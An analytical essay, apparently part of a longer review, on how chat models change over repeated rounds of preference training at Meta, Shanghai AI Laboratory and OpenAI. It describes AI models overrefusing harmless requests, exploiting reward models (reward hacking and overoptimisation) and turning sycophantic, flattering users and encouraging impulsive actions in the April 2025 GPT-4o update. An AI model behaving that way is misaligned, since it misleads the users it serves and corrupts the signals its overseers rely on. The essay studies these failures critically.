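Response length is the only trait for which Touvron and colleagues report a figure for every batch. The average response grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Most of the increase came between batches 5 and 11, when the average rose by 54% to 251.1. Over the next three batches it rose by only 3%, with averages of 250.9, 255.6 and 258.9.

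Answer length seems to be levelling off in these last values, but the project ended before anyone could tell. The target may also have been moving, as in the first section's toy example, because harder prompts may need longer answers. Prompts did not get longer after the sixth batch, when they averaged about 30 tokens, and conversations had no more turns at the end than at the start. Annotators may also have preferred longer answers, which the reward model would then have learned to favour. The published averages cannot separate these causes, since they come from a different set of prompts each week.

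### Scores by version

Touvron and colleagues compared successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. Llama 2-Chat was ahead on both after V3 when judged by Meta's own reward models. Its advantage was smaller when judged by GPT-4, which they expected to be more neutral, but the latest version still had a win rate above 60%.

Using the same opponent throughout is a good design because it avoids comparing raw scores from different reward models. The choice of judge is a bigger problem, because Meta had trained each version to score well with a reward model from the same series. The rising win rate therefore raises the same doubt as the rising reward scores at Anthropic. The same objection applies to a plot in which the distribution of reward scores moves upwards from the SFT policies to the RLHF versions. Touvron and colleagues interpret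 the plot as the gradual removal of the worst answers, which is probably right, but it would look much the same if the policies had learned to exploit the reward model.

Human judges were less favorable to the final 70-billion-parameter model, which won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT on more than 4,000 helpfulness prompts, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. Its win rate was about 53% with ties excluded. Both models had received the same system prompt, a block of general instructions placed before the conversation. When Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. Small differences between versions would be hard to interpret when one setting can move the result by eight points. Touvron and colleagues say they validated major versions with human evaluators, but they publish human win rates only for the final models.

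Red-teaming by human testers gives some evidence of change between versions. Over several months, Meta's experts tried to provoke each new internal version into violating its safety guidelines. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. The improvement is fairly convincing because this measure does not depend on a reward model and the testers could write new prompts each time. Touvron and colleagues give only the first and last values, so it isn't clear whether the rate was still falling or had nearly levelled off. They also report that each new candidate resisted about 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, but this is weaker evidence because Meta trained on data from those exercises.

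To test how much safety data to include, Meta also trained six models on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, both according to Meta's reward models. The model also refused more harmless requests. With all the safety data, it refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but such refusals were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. Adding safety data every week could therefore make a model drift towards overcaution while its average helpfulness score barely changed.

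### The check for overoptimisation

Touvron and colleagues recognised the risk of overoptimisation, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one of their two checks on the reward models, three annotators rated each of a set of responses on a seven-point scale, and the average reward score rose with the ratings. This is evidence that the scores tracked quality in general, but the check would need repeating for each version to show whether they continued to do so as the policy changed.

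For the other check, the Llama 2 team scored their policies with a more general reward model, trained on various public preference datasets. As in Anthropic's test with two halves of one dataset, the two models' scores should diverge if the policy was exploiting errors in one of them. The team observed no divergence and suggested that the iterative updates might be helping to prevent it.

This is the Llama 2 paper's most direct claim that refreshing the reward model controls overoptimisation, but the check was not very demanding. Meta had also trained its own reward models on public preference datasets, so the two kinds probably shared some errors. If both had learned to favour long answers, for example, a policy would have scored higher on both by writing longer answers.

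The general model may also have judged Llama 2-Chat's responses poorly. Touvron and colleagues do not give its accuracy, but they report that two publicly available reward models scored 52.8% and 53.8% on Meta's helpfulness pairs, where guessing would score 50%. A model with similar accuracy could still detect a large average difference between versions, since its random errors would partly cancel out over many prompts. It would be much less likely to detect a gradual decline in one aspect of quality.

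The policies may not have moved far enough for overoptimisation to appear. Choosing the best of K responses moves a policy by at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats from the policy that generated them. Touvron and colleagues do not state the K they used for training, but their plots go up to 100, which would give about 3.6 nats. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling up to 10 nats in a single round. Four successive versions could move further than one, but Meta would have optimised only modestly against each reward model before training another. PPO, which Meta used after V4, can optimise much harder, though Meta limited it with a KL penalty and stopped training early based on results on held-out prompts.

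Regular refreshes, small steps and a weak judge could each have produced the reported result. To isolate the effect of refreshing, Meta could have trained a second series of policies using the same steps but keeping the first reward model throughout. If the general model's scores had diverged for that series but not for the real one, that would have been good evidence for the hypothesis.

### Worse rhymes in V3

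Although the versions improved overall, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems with rhyming lines. The researchers noticed this by reading its output and did not give a measurement. Up to V3, Meta chose the training examples for each version only from responses written by the version before it, so V3 learned only from V2's responses. According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat was ahead of ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, so the aggregate scores did not show the regression.

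Touvron and colleagues relate the problem to forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn from new data, and leave its causes to future research. The design of the loop suggests one explanation. Every version restarted from the base model, so V3 could acquire V1's skills only if V2's selected responses still showed them. If V2 rhymed a little less well, or the reward model gave rhyme little weight when choosing the best of K poems, V3 would train on fewer good examples. Each later version could then get a little worse at a rare skill while the average score rose.

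From V4 onwards, Meta drew the training examples from the best responses of all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues report that this considerably improved performance and fixed the earlier problems, but they give no figures. The fix is plausible because each new version trains directly on examples of the old skills. It probably also makes the loop more stable, since a pool that keeps V1's and V2's responses changes less between versions than one that Meta replaces each time. However, the change makes later versions harder to compare with earlier ones.

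Other things changed at about the same time. After V3, Meta added Ghost Attention, a technique that helps the model follow an instruction, such as "act as Oscar Wilde", throughout a long conversation. After V4 it added PPO. The annotators' prompts were also getting harder, and the reward models had more data. No step after V3 therefore isolates the effect of a refreshed reward model, and there was no gold reward to check any version against.

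### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 2-Chat's successor. The team ran six rounds, each with new preference data and new examples for supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 405 billion parameters. It replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needed less computing power and performed better in its tests. It now used the reward model mainly to choose the best of 10 to 30 responses for supervised fine-tuning. In every round the team trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but ran DPO mainly on the most recent batches so that the pairs would resemble the current policy's responses.

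Several of Llama 3's changes relate to the near ties that had accumulated in Llama 2's data. The Llama 3 team discarded pairs in which the annotator only slightly or marginally preferred one response. It asked annotators to improve some of the preferred responses by editing them or prompting the model to revise them, which created a third response ranked above the other two. It also made the prompts more complex as the model improved. For Llama 2, Meta had added a margin to the reward model's training objective, which pushed the scores of clearly different responses further apart and raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

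In its account of these rounds, the team gives no accuracy or win rate for any single round. Early rounds produced data with too many emojis and exclamation marks and an overly apologetic tone. The team corrected this by hand, filtering the data and limiting the proportion of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry". A chart of apologies over the six rounds would partly reflect this filtering.

In early experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on code it had generated itself did not help and could even make it worse. The team then analysed and ran the generated programs, sent errors back to the model for correction, and kept only the examples that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The team repeated this over several rounds and reports that the model improved after each one. The team lacked such a test of correctness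 for most conversations.

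## Fifteen generations of Meta's CharacterFlywheel, 2024–2025

Meta never published next-batch accuracy for Llama 2's reward models, but a different team at the company published it for a product that lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can create a character by writing instructions for its personality and way of talking. The team cared mainly about whether people kept talking to the characters, and less about how useful the answers were.

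CharacterFlywheel, Meta's process for improving the underlying model, produced 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025, about one every four weeks. Llama 2-Chat had a third as many versions. The team developed V1 to V7 before the public launch in July 2024 and tested V8 to V15 on live users.

### The cycle

A typical cycle after the launch ran as follows:

1. The team sampled conversations from internal testers and from live users.
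2. Annotators compared responses. For static chats they judged replies to a fixed conversation history. For interactive chats they talked with the character themselves and compared replies at each turn.
3. The team retrained its reward models on the new comparisons together with all the old ones.
4. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, mostly on responses chosen by rejection sampling, and kept a prompt's best response only if its score passed a threshold.
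5. It ran DPO on a small set of pairs, as a patch for urgent safety and style problems.
6. It ran online reinforcement learning, in which the policy wrote final replies to partial conversations and a reward model scored them.
7. It released the new version to a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, and compared them for a week with an equally large group using the current model. This is an A/B test.

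A KL penalty limited how far the policy moved during step 6. The reference policy was a moving average of the starting checkpoint and later ones, so it followed the policy. Unlike a penalty towards an SFT policy, such a penalty slows the policy down without tying it to one starting point.

The A/B test is the main advantage of this loop over Anthropic's and Llama 2's. It directly measures engagement, which is what Meta wanted, though that goal is also the test's weakness. Users did not know which version they had, and their choices trained neither version's reward model during the test.

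### Engagement and benefit

Meta measured engagement in two ways. Engagement breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. Because depth leaves out inactive users, a version that brought back many people who each sent one message could lower depth even if nobody sent fewer messages than before.

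Neither measure shows whether talking to a character leaves people better off. UT Austin's page on AI companions lists round-the-clock emotional support and social skills practice as benefits, but warns of relationships that never naturally end and never challenge the user. Both traits would probably raise engagement.

Some developers argue that engagement is a reasonable proxy for benefit. *SAGE* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly rewrites the instructions for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, mainly to increase the share of users who return the next day. Its developers chose this measure over clinical questionnaires because it needs no survey, so no data are lost when people stop answering. They cite an earlier finding that people who used Ash more also improved more on PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. This is better support than most products have, but people who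 are recovering may find it easier to keep using an app, and the association may weaken once developers optimise for return visits. A link between engagement and health in a mental health app is also weak evidence about a role-playing character on Instagram.

Limits on what a character may do have to come from outside the engagement loop. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Sheds Light on AI Companions* recounts a Reuters report on an internal Meta document that permitted the company's Messenger chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. An A/B test on engagement would not have flagged that rule. Meta says it screened CharacterFlywheel's versions with automated safety evaluations and red-teaming before deployment.

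### Each new batch undid the refresh

From September to December 2024, Meta trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to a given date, and tested every model on every batch. The table gives each model's accuracy on its own batch and on the next one.

| Reward model trained on data up to | Static chats: own batch | Static chats: next batch | Interactive chats: own batch | Interactive chats: next batch |
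|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 18 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 18 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 29 | 74.2% | | 66.9% | |

The reward model's accuracy on static chats was, in chronological order, 72.5, 57.2, 72.1, 55.7, 72.5, 61.9 and 74.2 percent. Each refresh restored its accuracy, which then fell again on the next batch. Accuracy on interactive chats followed the same pattern at a lower level, and the September and October models did barely better than chance on the next batch.

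Closer pairs, which lower the maximum possible accuracy, don't fully explain the drop. On the October static batch, the September model scored 57.2% and the October model 72.1%. Both models judged the same pairs, so at least 72% of the labels were predictable, and the October model had learned something the September model had missed.

Two other results in the grid make it harder to say what the models missed. The September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the October, November and December static batches, but it should have got worse with each batch if the policy had been moving steadily away from where it stood in September. The September and October models scored 55.8% and 55.7% on November's pairs, so adding the October comparisons did not help with the next batch. Refreshing mostly improved the reward model's accuracy on pairs that Meta had already collected.

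One explanation is that optimisation removes the differences between responses that a reward model has learned to score. For example, if a reward model has learned that people like short, playful replies, a policy trained against it writes them nearly all the time. Those traits then no longer distinguish the two responses in a pair, so annotators choose on other grounds, which the reward model has not learned. This would account for both the sudden fall and the September model's flat accuracy afterwards.

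The other explanation, which has little to do with the policy, is that each batch had its own mix of characters, conversation topics and annotators, and the reward model learned preferences specific to that batch. Meta partly favors this explanation, concluding that each batch captures relatively distinct preference patterns. Meta could have distinguished the two explanations by including pairs written by one fixed old policy in every batch. If the reward model's accuracy had dropped on those pairs too, the cause would have been a change in the annotators or prompts.

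The sawtooth's three drops were 15.3, 16.4 and 10.6 points on static chats, and 10.5, 13.4 and 8.2 points on interactive chats. It is mildly encouraging that the last drop was the smallest in both series even though the gap between batches was the longest, at 41 days. But the second drop was larger than the first in both series, and one smaller drop is too little to show that the swings were dying out.

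Meta also tested all four models on the pooled data up to December 29. Accuracy on static chats rose with each model, from 65.2% to 67.2%, 72.0% and 74.6%, which Meta cites as evidence that the loop steadily accumulates preference quality. Much of this rise comes from the test's design, because the December model had trained on every batch in the pool, while the September model had not trained on three of them. On the September batch, which all four models had trained on, accuracy rose only 1.7 points, from 72.5% to 74.2%, compared with 9.4 points on the pool. The gain was clearer on interactive chats, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 64.4% on the September batch and from 57.3% to 65.0% on the pool.

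Noisy labels may also hide some improvement. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair in a set drawn from user traffic. When Meta tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, reward models trained with and without some of this data both scored 59% to 60%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training on the data raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. A grid restricted to unanimous pairs would have shown more clearly what each refresh achieved.

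### How much the reward model overstated progress

Before the launch, Meta had both people and a reward model compare each version with the one before it. The human win rates from V3 to V7 were 50.4%, 50.2%, 52.0%, 51.3% and 52.5%. The reward model's were 56.5%, 57.4%, 57.6%, 56.2% and 56.5%. Both win rates favored the newer version every time, but the reward model's were higher.

Converting each win rate to a score gap with the Bradley–Terry formula and adding up the gaps gives a rough comparison. The human judgements imply that V7 would beat V2 about 56% of the time, while the reward model's scores imply about 80%. Some of this difference arises because people sometimes pick the worse of two responses by mistake, which pulls their win rates towards 50%, whereas a reward model gives the same response the same score every time. But the difference is large enough that overoptimisation probably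 contributed to it, as it did at Anthropic.

Meta's independent check supports the lower figure. People also compared each version with GPT-4o, and the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for V2 to 46.2% for V7. Under the same formula, that rise implies V7 would beat V2 about 58% of the time. This is some of the better evidence from the run because the opponent stayed the same and the judges were human. However, V3 did slightly worse than V2, and V5 accounted for more than half of the total gain. Meta stopped publishing the comparison after V7, when it switched to A/B tests, so the longest series with a fixed opponent ends before any of the versions in the reward-model grid.

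### The failure of V12

After the launch, Meta tracked each version's win rate under two reward models, one trained on internal testers' conversations and the other on live users' conversations. The win rate is how often a reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's on the same prompts. The table shows both win rates beside the change in engagement from the A/B tests.

| Version | Internal-traffic reward model: win rate | User-traffic reward model: win rate | Breadth | Depth |
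|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

V12, released in November 2024, had the highest user-traffic win rate of any version, 70.7%, but users engaged with it no more than with the model it was meant to replace. Breadth rose 0.05%, which is indistinguishable from zero, and depth fell 2.9%. The drop in depth may have been very small (95% confidence interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). The contrast with V11 and V13, which each raised depth by nearly a fifth, is a stronger sign that V12 failed.

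Meta concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable, and that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations that reward model was built from. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of overoptimisation in simulation, but here the gold reward was engagement measured on live users.

Several of Meta's other signals would not have revealed a problem. A second reward model for user traffic, which compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one, gave V12 a 66.8% win rate. Scores from Meta's models for predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up generally rose from V7 to V12. Of these models, only the internal-traffic reward model gave V12 an unfavourable result, a 43.7% win rate. It had been trained on different conversations, so it was less likely to share the other models' errors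 than the second reward models in the Anthropic and Llama 2 checks were.

### The 65% ceiling

After V12, Meta decided to keep each version's reward-model win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the internal and user win rates as a warning. Meta says that V13 to V15 stayed within these limits and that engagement recovered.

Engagement recovered with V13, which raised depth by 19.4%. Undoing V12's loss could account for at most about three points of that. It is much less clear whether the win-rate ceiling caused the recovery. V14 produced the largest gain in breadth of any version with a user-traffic win rate of 68.1%, and V11 produced the second-largest with 66.5%. A strict 65% ceiling on user traffic would have blocked both, along with the one failure. Elsewhere Meta gives the limit as 70%, which would have allowed V11 and V14.

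The user-traffic win rate was a good guide to the gain in breadth for every version except V12. Among the other seven, the gain rose with the win rate almost in order, from V8 at the bottom to V14 at the top. An overoptimisation curve should look roughly like this when one point lies past the peak, so the peak can't be located from these versions. The evidence places it somewhere above 68%, if it is a fixed number at all, and a change in the reward model or the training data would probably move it.

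A large disagreement between the two reward models looks like the better warning. The two win rates were 27 points apart for V12, and the next largest gap was about 11 points, for V14. The three versions with the lowest internal win rates, V12, V8 and V15, also had the three smallest changes in breadth. With only one failure, either rule could be a coincidence. Testing them would require training a few more policies past 70% and releasing them to users, which few companies would want to do.

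Meta used its models of thumbs-up and continued conversation as extra scores for ranking responses in rejection sampling, rather than training policies directly against them. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was saying thank you and good night, so a policy could raise its score with flattery. Users also tended to rate the concrete answer that followed an early clarifying question rather than the question itself, so the thumbs-up model gave long answers higher scores than questions.

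### Traits that swung and traits that kept moving

Meta tracked about a dozen traits across versions and describes several of them as temporary overshoots that later versions corrected. The clearest case is false refusals, where the model declines a harmless request. On internal conversations, the false refusal rate rose from 17.0% in V4 to 29.0% in V5, then fell to 19.8% by V9. Meta attributes the rise to overcautious safety tuning, which later rounds recalibrated.

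The rate did not settle after that. It was 15.5% in V12, 19.1% in V13, 13.0% in V14 and 14.6% in V15, which are changes of +3.6, −6.1 and +1.6 points. The first three changes in the run, before the jump, were all smaller than 2 points. On user conversations, the rate fell from 48.8% in V9 to 14.9% in V14, then rose to 20.4% in V15.

Meta's other main example is emoji use, which it reports spiked in V11 and V12 and rose 238.5% over the run. The spike showed up in the emoji metric and in V12's poor engagement, and the team moderated it in V13 to V15 by changing the annotation guidelines and the data mix.

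The team's results table does not support this account of an emoji spike. The share of responses containing an emoji was 27.8% in V1, 15.9% in V11 and 16.7% in V12, and the table gives no later value. The reported 238.5% rise matches a different row, responses containing a list, which went from 3.9% in V2 to 13.2% in V15. Other figures in Meta's discussion also seem to be attached to the wrong measure. Meta reports a 39.9% reduction in instruction violations on a broader test set, but 39.9% is exactly the fall in emoji use from V1 to V12. If Meta had instead mislabelled the table's rows, emoji use would have been higher in V14 and V15 than in V12, so the table still would not show a correction. There may well have been an emoji spike, since the team looked at the outputs and acted on what it saw, but the published numbers do not show one.

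The fall in instruction violations is better documented. A character violates its instructions when, for example, it adopts the wrong tone or refuses an appropriate topic. Meta had a language model judge mildly adversarial chats by internal users and experts, and the violation rate from V2 to V8 was 26.6%, 22.6%, 17.9%, 22.2%, 13.7%, 7.5% and 5.8%. Annotators had been marking violations and editing responses to remove them, so the training data directly targeted these violations. The rate was still falling at the last measurement.

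Other traits drifted:

- The share of responses with positive sentiment never fell from one version to the next between V1 and V8. It rose from 47.3% to 63.0%, and the largest step, more than 7 points, came last. Meta counts this as an improvement, and the table gives no values after V8.
- Average response length fell from 67.8 tokens in V8 to 44.8 in V15, although Meta describes length as relatively stable. Llama 2-Chat's responses grew longer over its rounds, so repeated training does not always lengthen answers. People in a casual chat probably prefer shorter replies.
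- Scores on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, fell from 70.0% in V8 to 55.8% in V14. Scores on HumanEval, another programming test, stayed between about 74% and 79% over the same versions, so the decline may be specific to MBPP's format.

### Fresh prompts and inherited habits

Meta ran one controlled test of how much fresh data matters. It trained two policies from the same checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the policy trained on the fresh prompts had 1.6% higher breadth and 10.6% higher depth.

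This is good evidence that up-to-date data helps, and it isolates the effect more cleanly than the Anthropic experiment or anything published for Llama 2. But the test varied the prompts and kept the reward model fixed. A prompt in this product is a partial conversation that includes the character's earlier replies, so training on fresh prompts gives the policy practice at continuing the kind of conversation it will face. Measuring the value of refreshing the reward model would require a separate test that compares a refreshed reward model with an old one and keeps everything else the same.

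A second experiment showed that fresh prompts also carry a risk. To reduce emoji use, Meta removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so emoji could not raise a response's score. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Meta attributes the rise to the tendency of language models to imitate the style of earlier turns in a conversation, since the earlier turns in the training prompts contained emoji.

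If so, the loop has a second feedback route that bypasses the reward model. A policy that overuses emoji fills its conversations with them, those conversations become the next round's prompts, and the next policy picks up the habit and may strengthen it. Using only the freshest prompts would tighten this feedback. Refreshing the reward model would not remove it, because in this experiment the habit grew even when the reward model could not detect it. Meta now edits the prompts, for instance by cleaning up repetitive phrases, and reports that such phrases fell by 60% in live conversations.

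### "Fundamentally stable and convergent"

Meta concludes that its process is "fundamentally stable and convergent", because temporary problems reliably disappeared within a few versions. The claim is reasonable if it means a team with good monitoring can find and fix its own regressions. In most of the cases Meta describes, people noticed a problem and then changed the guidelines, filtered the data or collected extra preference pairs.

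The run does not show whether the loop of preferences, reward model and policy would settle on its own. In the toy example, the swings die out without anyone adjusting the rule, but at Meta, people changed the rule between versions. Without those changes, false refusals might have fallen after V5 or stayed at 29%.

The engagement results don't show convergence either. If the policy had been approaching a fixed point, the gains should have shrunk with each version, but the gain in breadth was largest for V14, the second-to-last version. V15's gain was close to zero, which could be the start of a plateau or just a weak version, like V8 and V12. Meta describes the engagement record as sustained improvement, which also implies that engagement had not converged.

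The gains are real, since users were assigned to versions at random, but it is hard to say how many of them came from iterated training. Meta reports that seven of the eight versions after launch had positive results. Going by the confidence intervals, only four of the eight, V10, V11, V13 and V14, had a clear gain on both measures. Other changes could account for much of the gain in three of the eight:

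- V9 introduced images that users could request. Meta measured a 1.7% gain in breadth over text-only versions, which equals V9's whole gain.
- V10 let the model decide for itself when to send an image. Meta calls this the main driver of V10's 2.1% gain, though the version had other improvements too.
- V14 was much better at replying in the user's language. The share of replies that matched the language of users writing Hindi in the Latin alphabet doubled from 45% to 90% between V13 and V14, and the figure for Spanish went from 58% to 92%. Some of V14's 8.8% gain in breadth probably came from people who could now use the product properly.

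During the run, Meta also switched its reinforcement-learning algorithm from an online form of DPO to a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that do better than the group average. That switch alone raised breadth by 1.5% in an A/B test. Meta says that model updates do not account for all of the product's overall growth in engagement.

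A new version may be more engaging at first because it is new, and a one-week test can't show whether that effect fades. Keeping a small group of users on V8 until the following spring would have shown how much of the gain lasted.

Meta caught the problem with V12 because it affected what Meta was measuring. Meta's two reward models diverged, and a week of real use confirmed that engagement had not improved. A trait that raised engagement while leaving users worse off would pass both checks, because it would score well on the internal reward model if testers enjoyed it and would succeed in the A/B test. The steady rise in positive sentiment could be harmless warmth or the early part of a drift towards telling people what they want to hear. To distinguish the two, Meta would need a measure beyond engagement, such as users' well-being some months later or ratings from people outside the conversation.

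## InternLM2, GPT-4o and other partly reported production loops

Production RLHF is rarely a single pass, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but few developers have published anything like Meta's batch-by-batch accuracy grid for CharacterFlywheel. Developers usually publish a description of the method, a before-and-after comparison, or an explanation of something that went wrong.

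### InternLM2's patches

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes three rounds of online RLHF on 7- and 20-billion-parameter chat models built by Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. The InternLM2 team used one reward model, compared with Llama 2's two, with a different system prompt for each kind of preference, and trained it on up to 2.4 million preference pairs.

The team updated the reward model by two routes. On the fast path, researchers looked after each round for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earned high scores without being good answers. To expose a shortcut, they built preference pairs by comparing responses from early and late in that round's PPO training. Presumably they marked the early response as better, since the policy had not yet learned the shortcut. The team reports that 20 to 100 such pairs largely stopped the reward model from rewarding a given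 shortcut, but gives no measurement.

A hundred pairs is about 0.004% of the data. The training objective may help explain how so few could matter. It multiplies the usual loss on each pair by a factor that depends on P, the probability that the reward model assigns to the labelled preference. The factor is 1 when P is below one half, meaning the model ranks the pair wrongly, and 4(1 − P)² otherwise. A pair that the model ranks correctly with 90% confidence counts for only 4% of its usual loss, while a pair in which the model still prefers an exploit counts in full. Near ties also keep much of their weight (81% at P = 0.55), although their labels are the noisiest and the Llama 3 team discarded them.

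On the slow path, professional annotators compared responses from the SFT policy and from early and late PPO policies, to make the reward model more reliable at high scores. Labelling was slow, so each round used only the preferences available when it started, which might not cover the current policy's responses.

A delay like this can make a loop harder to interpret. In the first section's toy example with k = 0.5, suppose each round corrects the value from two rounds earlier instead of the latest one. Starting from 18 and 18, the trait goes 6, 6, 12, 12, 9, 9. It still settles at 10, but each swing lasts twice as long, and the first three values alone (18, 18, 6) would look like a sudden drop.

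The team reports no results for individual rounds, only for the SFT policies and the final ones:

| Benchmark | Who or what judges | 7B: SFT | 7B: final | 20B: SFT | 20B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.9% | 11.3% | 8.0% | 21.8% |
| CompassArena (win rate) | GPT-4 Turbo | 14.1% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 31.4% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | A language model | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
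| AlignBench (out of 10) | A language model | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval (accuracy) | Fixed rules | 48.5% | 45.9% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

Scores rose on all four benchmarks that a language model judged but fell on IFEval, where a program checks whether the response obeyed instructions such as using a certain keyword or only lower-case letters. The team's discussion of IFEval quotes 48.5 and 48.7 as InternLM2's scores, but these are the SFT policies' scores. Possibly the reward model and the judges gave high scores to the same style of answer, and the policy moved towards that style and followed instructions less literally. Results on other automatically scored tests were mixed, with the 7-billion-parameter model losing 2.4 points on the HumanEval programming test and gaining 5 on MBPP. Without the intermediate policies, nobody outside the team can tell whether IFEval scores fell in the first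 round and stayed there or kept falling.

The team also tested its reward model on Anthropic's public data from 2022. The model was 75.1% accurate on pairs from Anthropic's context-distilled model and 67.0% accurate on pairs from its online policies. UltraRM and QwenRM, reward models from two other groups, had gaps of 9.7 and 9.4 points between the same two sets, and Anthropic's own gap was 7 points. Anthropic's policies had never trained against the three later reward models, so they could not have found exploits specific to them. The gaps support Anthropic's view that the online pairs were harder to tell apart, though the reward models may still share some errors.

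### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on May 2 and describes how the company trains its updates.

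OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with new post-training. Post-training starts with a pre-trained base model, which is fine-tuned on examples from people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then uses a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to the use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers.

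Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and 20% on user feedback, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. Then two changes each move 10 percentage points of weight to user feedback. With only one of them, the flattering answer still scores 0.1 points lower, but with both it scores 0.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards flattery instead of away from it.

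OpenAI's checks did not catch this. The offline evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI decided to release it based on the user data. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts a New York Times report that an internal team had warned about sycophancy in a planned update and that management overrode the team because engagement took priority. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing.

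Meta's A/B test caught V12 because engagement failed to rise, whereas many users at first enjoyed the fault in OpenAI's update. A longer test might have helped OpenAI, which says it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI monitored the release for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

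### One bad step, perhaps after some drift

The April release of GPT-4o looks mainly like a single bad update. OpenAI changed the reward mix, complaints followed within days, and the company could identify a mechanism. Each update starts again from a pre-trained base model, so the release would not have inherited sycophancy directly from the previous version's weights, though it could have acquired it from training data written by existing models.

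There is also some evidence of earlier drift. In Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blames "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its first explanation describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of its training, so the April signal may have added to an existing influence. According to The Decoder, OpenAI trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices in millions of head-to-head comparisons. Repeated use of such data would have pushed successive updates in the same direction.

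The rollback doesn't show whether the sycophancy came from one bad step or from gradual drift, because the previous version would be less sycophantic than the April one either way. OpenAI could find out by running the same sycophancy test on every version since May 2024. A bad step would appear as a roughly flat series followed by a jump, and drift as a steady climb. Retraining the April update several times, leaving out one change each time, would then show how much the thumbs signal contributed and how much came from the combination of changes.

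After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, which would make such a series possible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default, gives over two thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier versions. This comparison is useful, but it is not a series, and much more than the reward signals had changed by then.

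### Goblins across three generations

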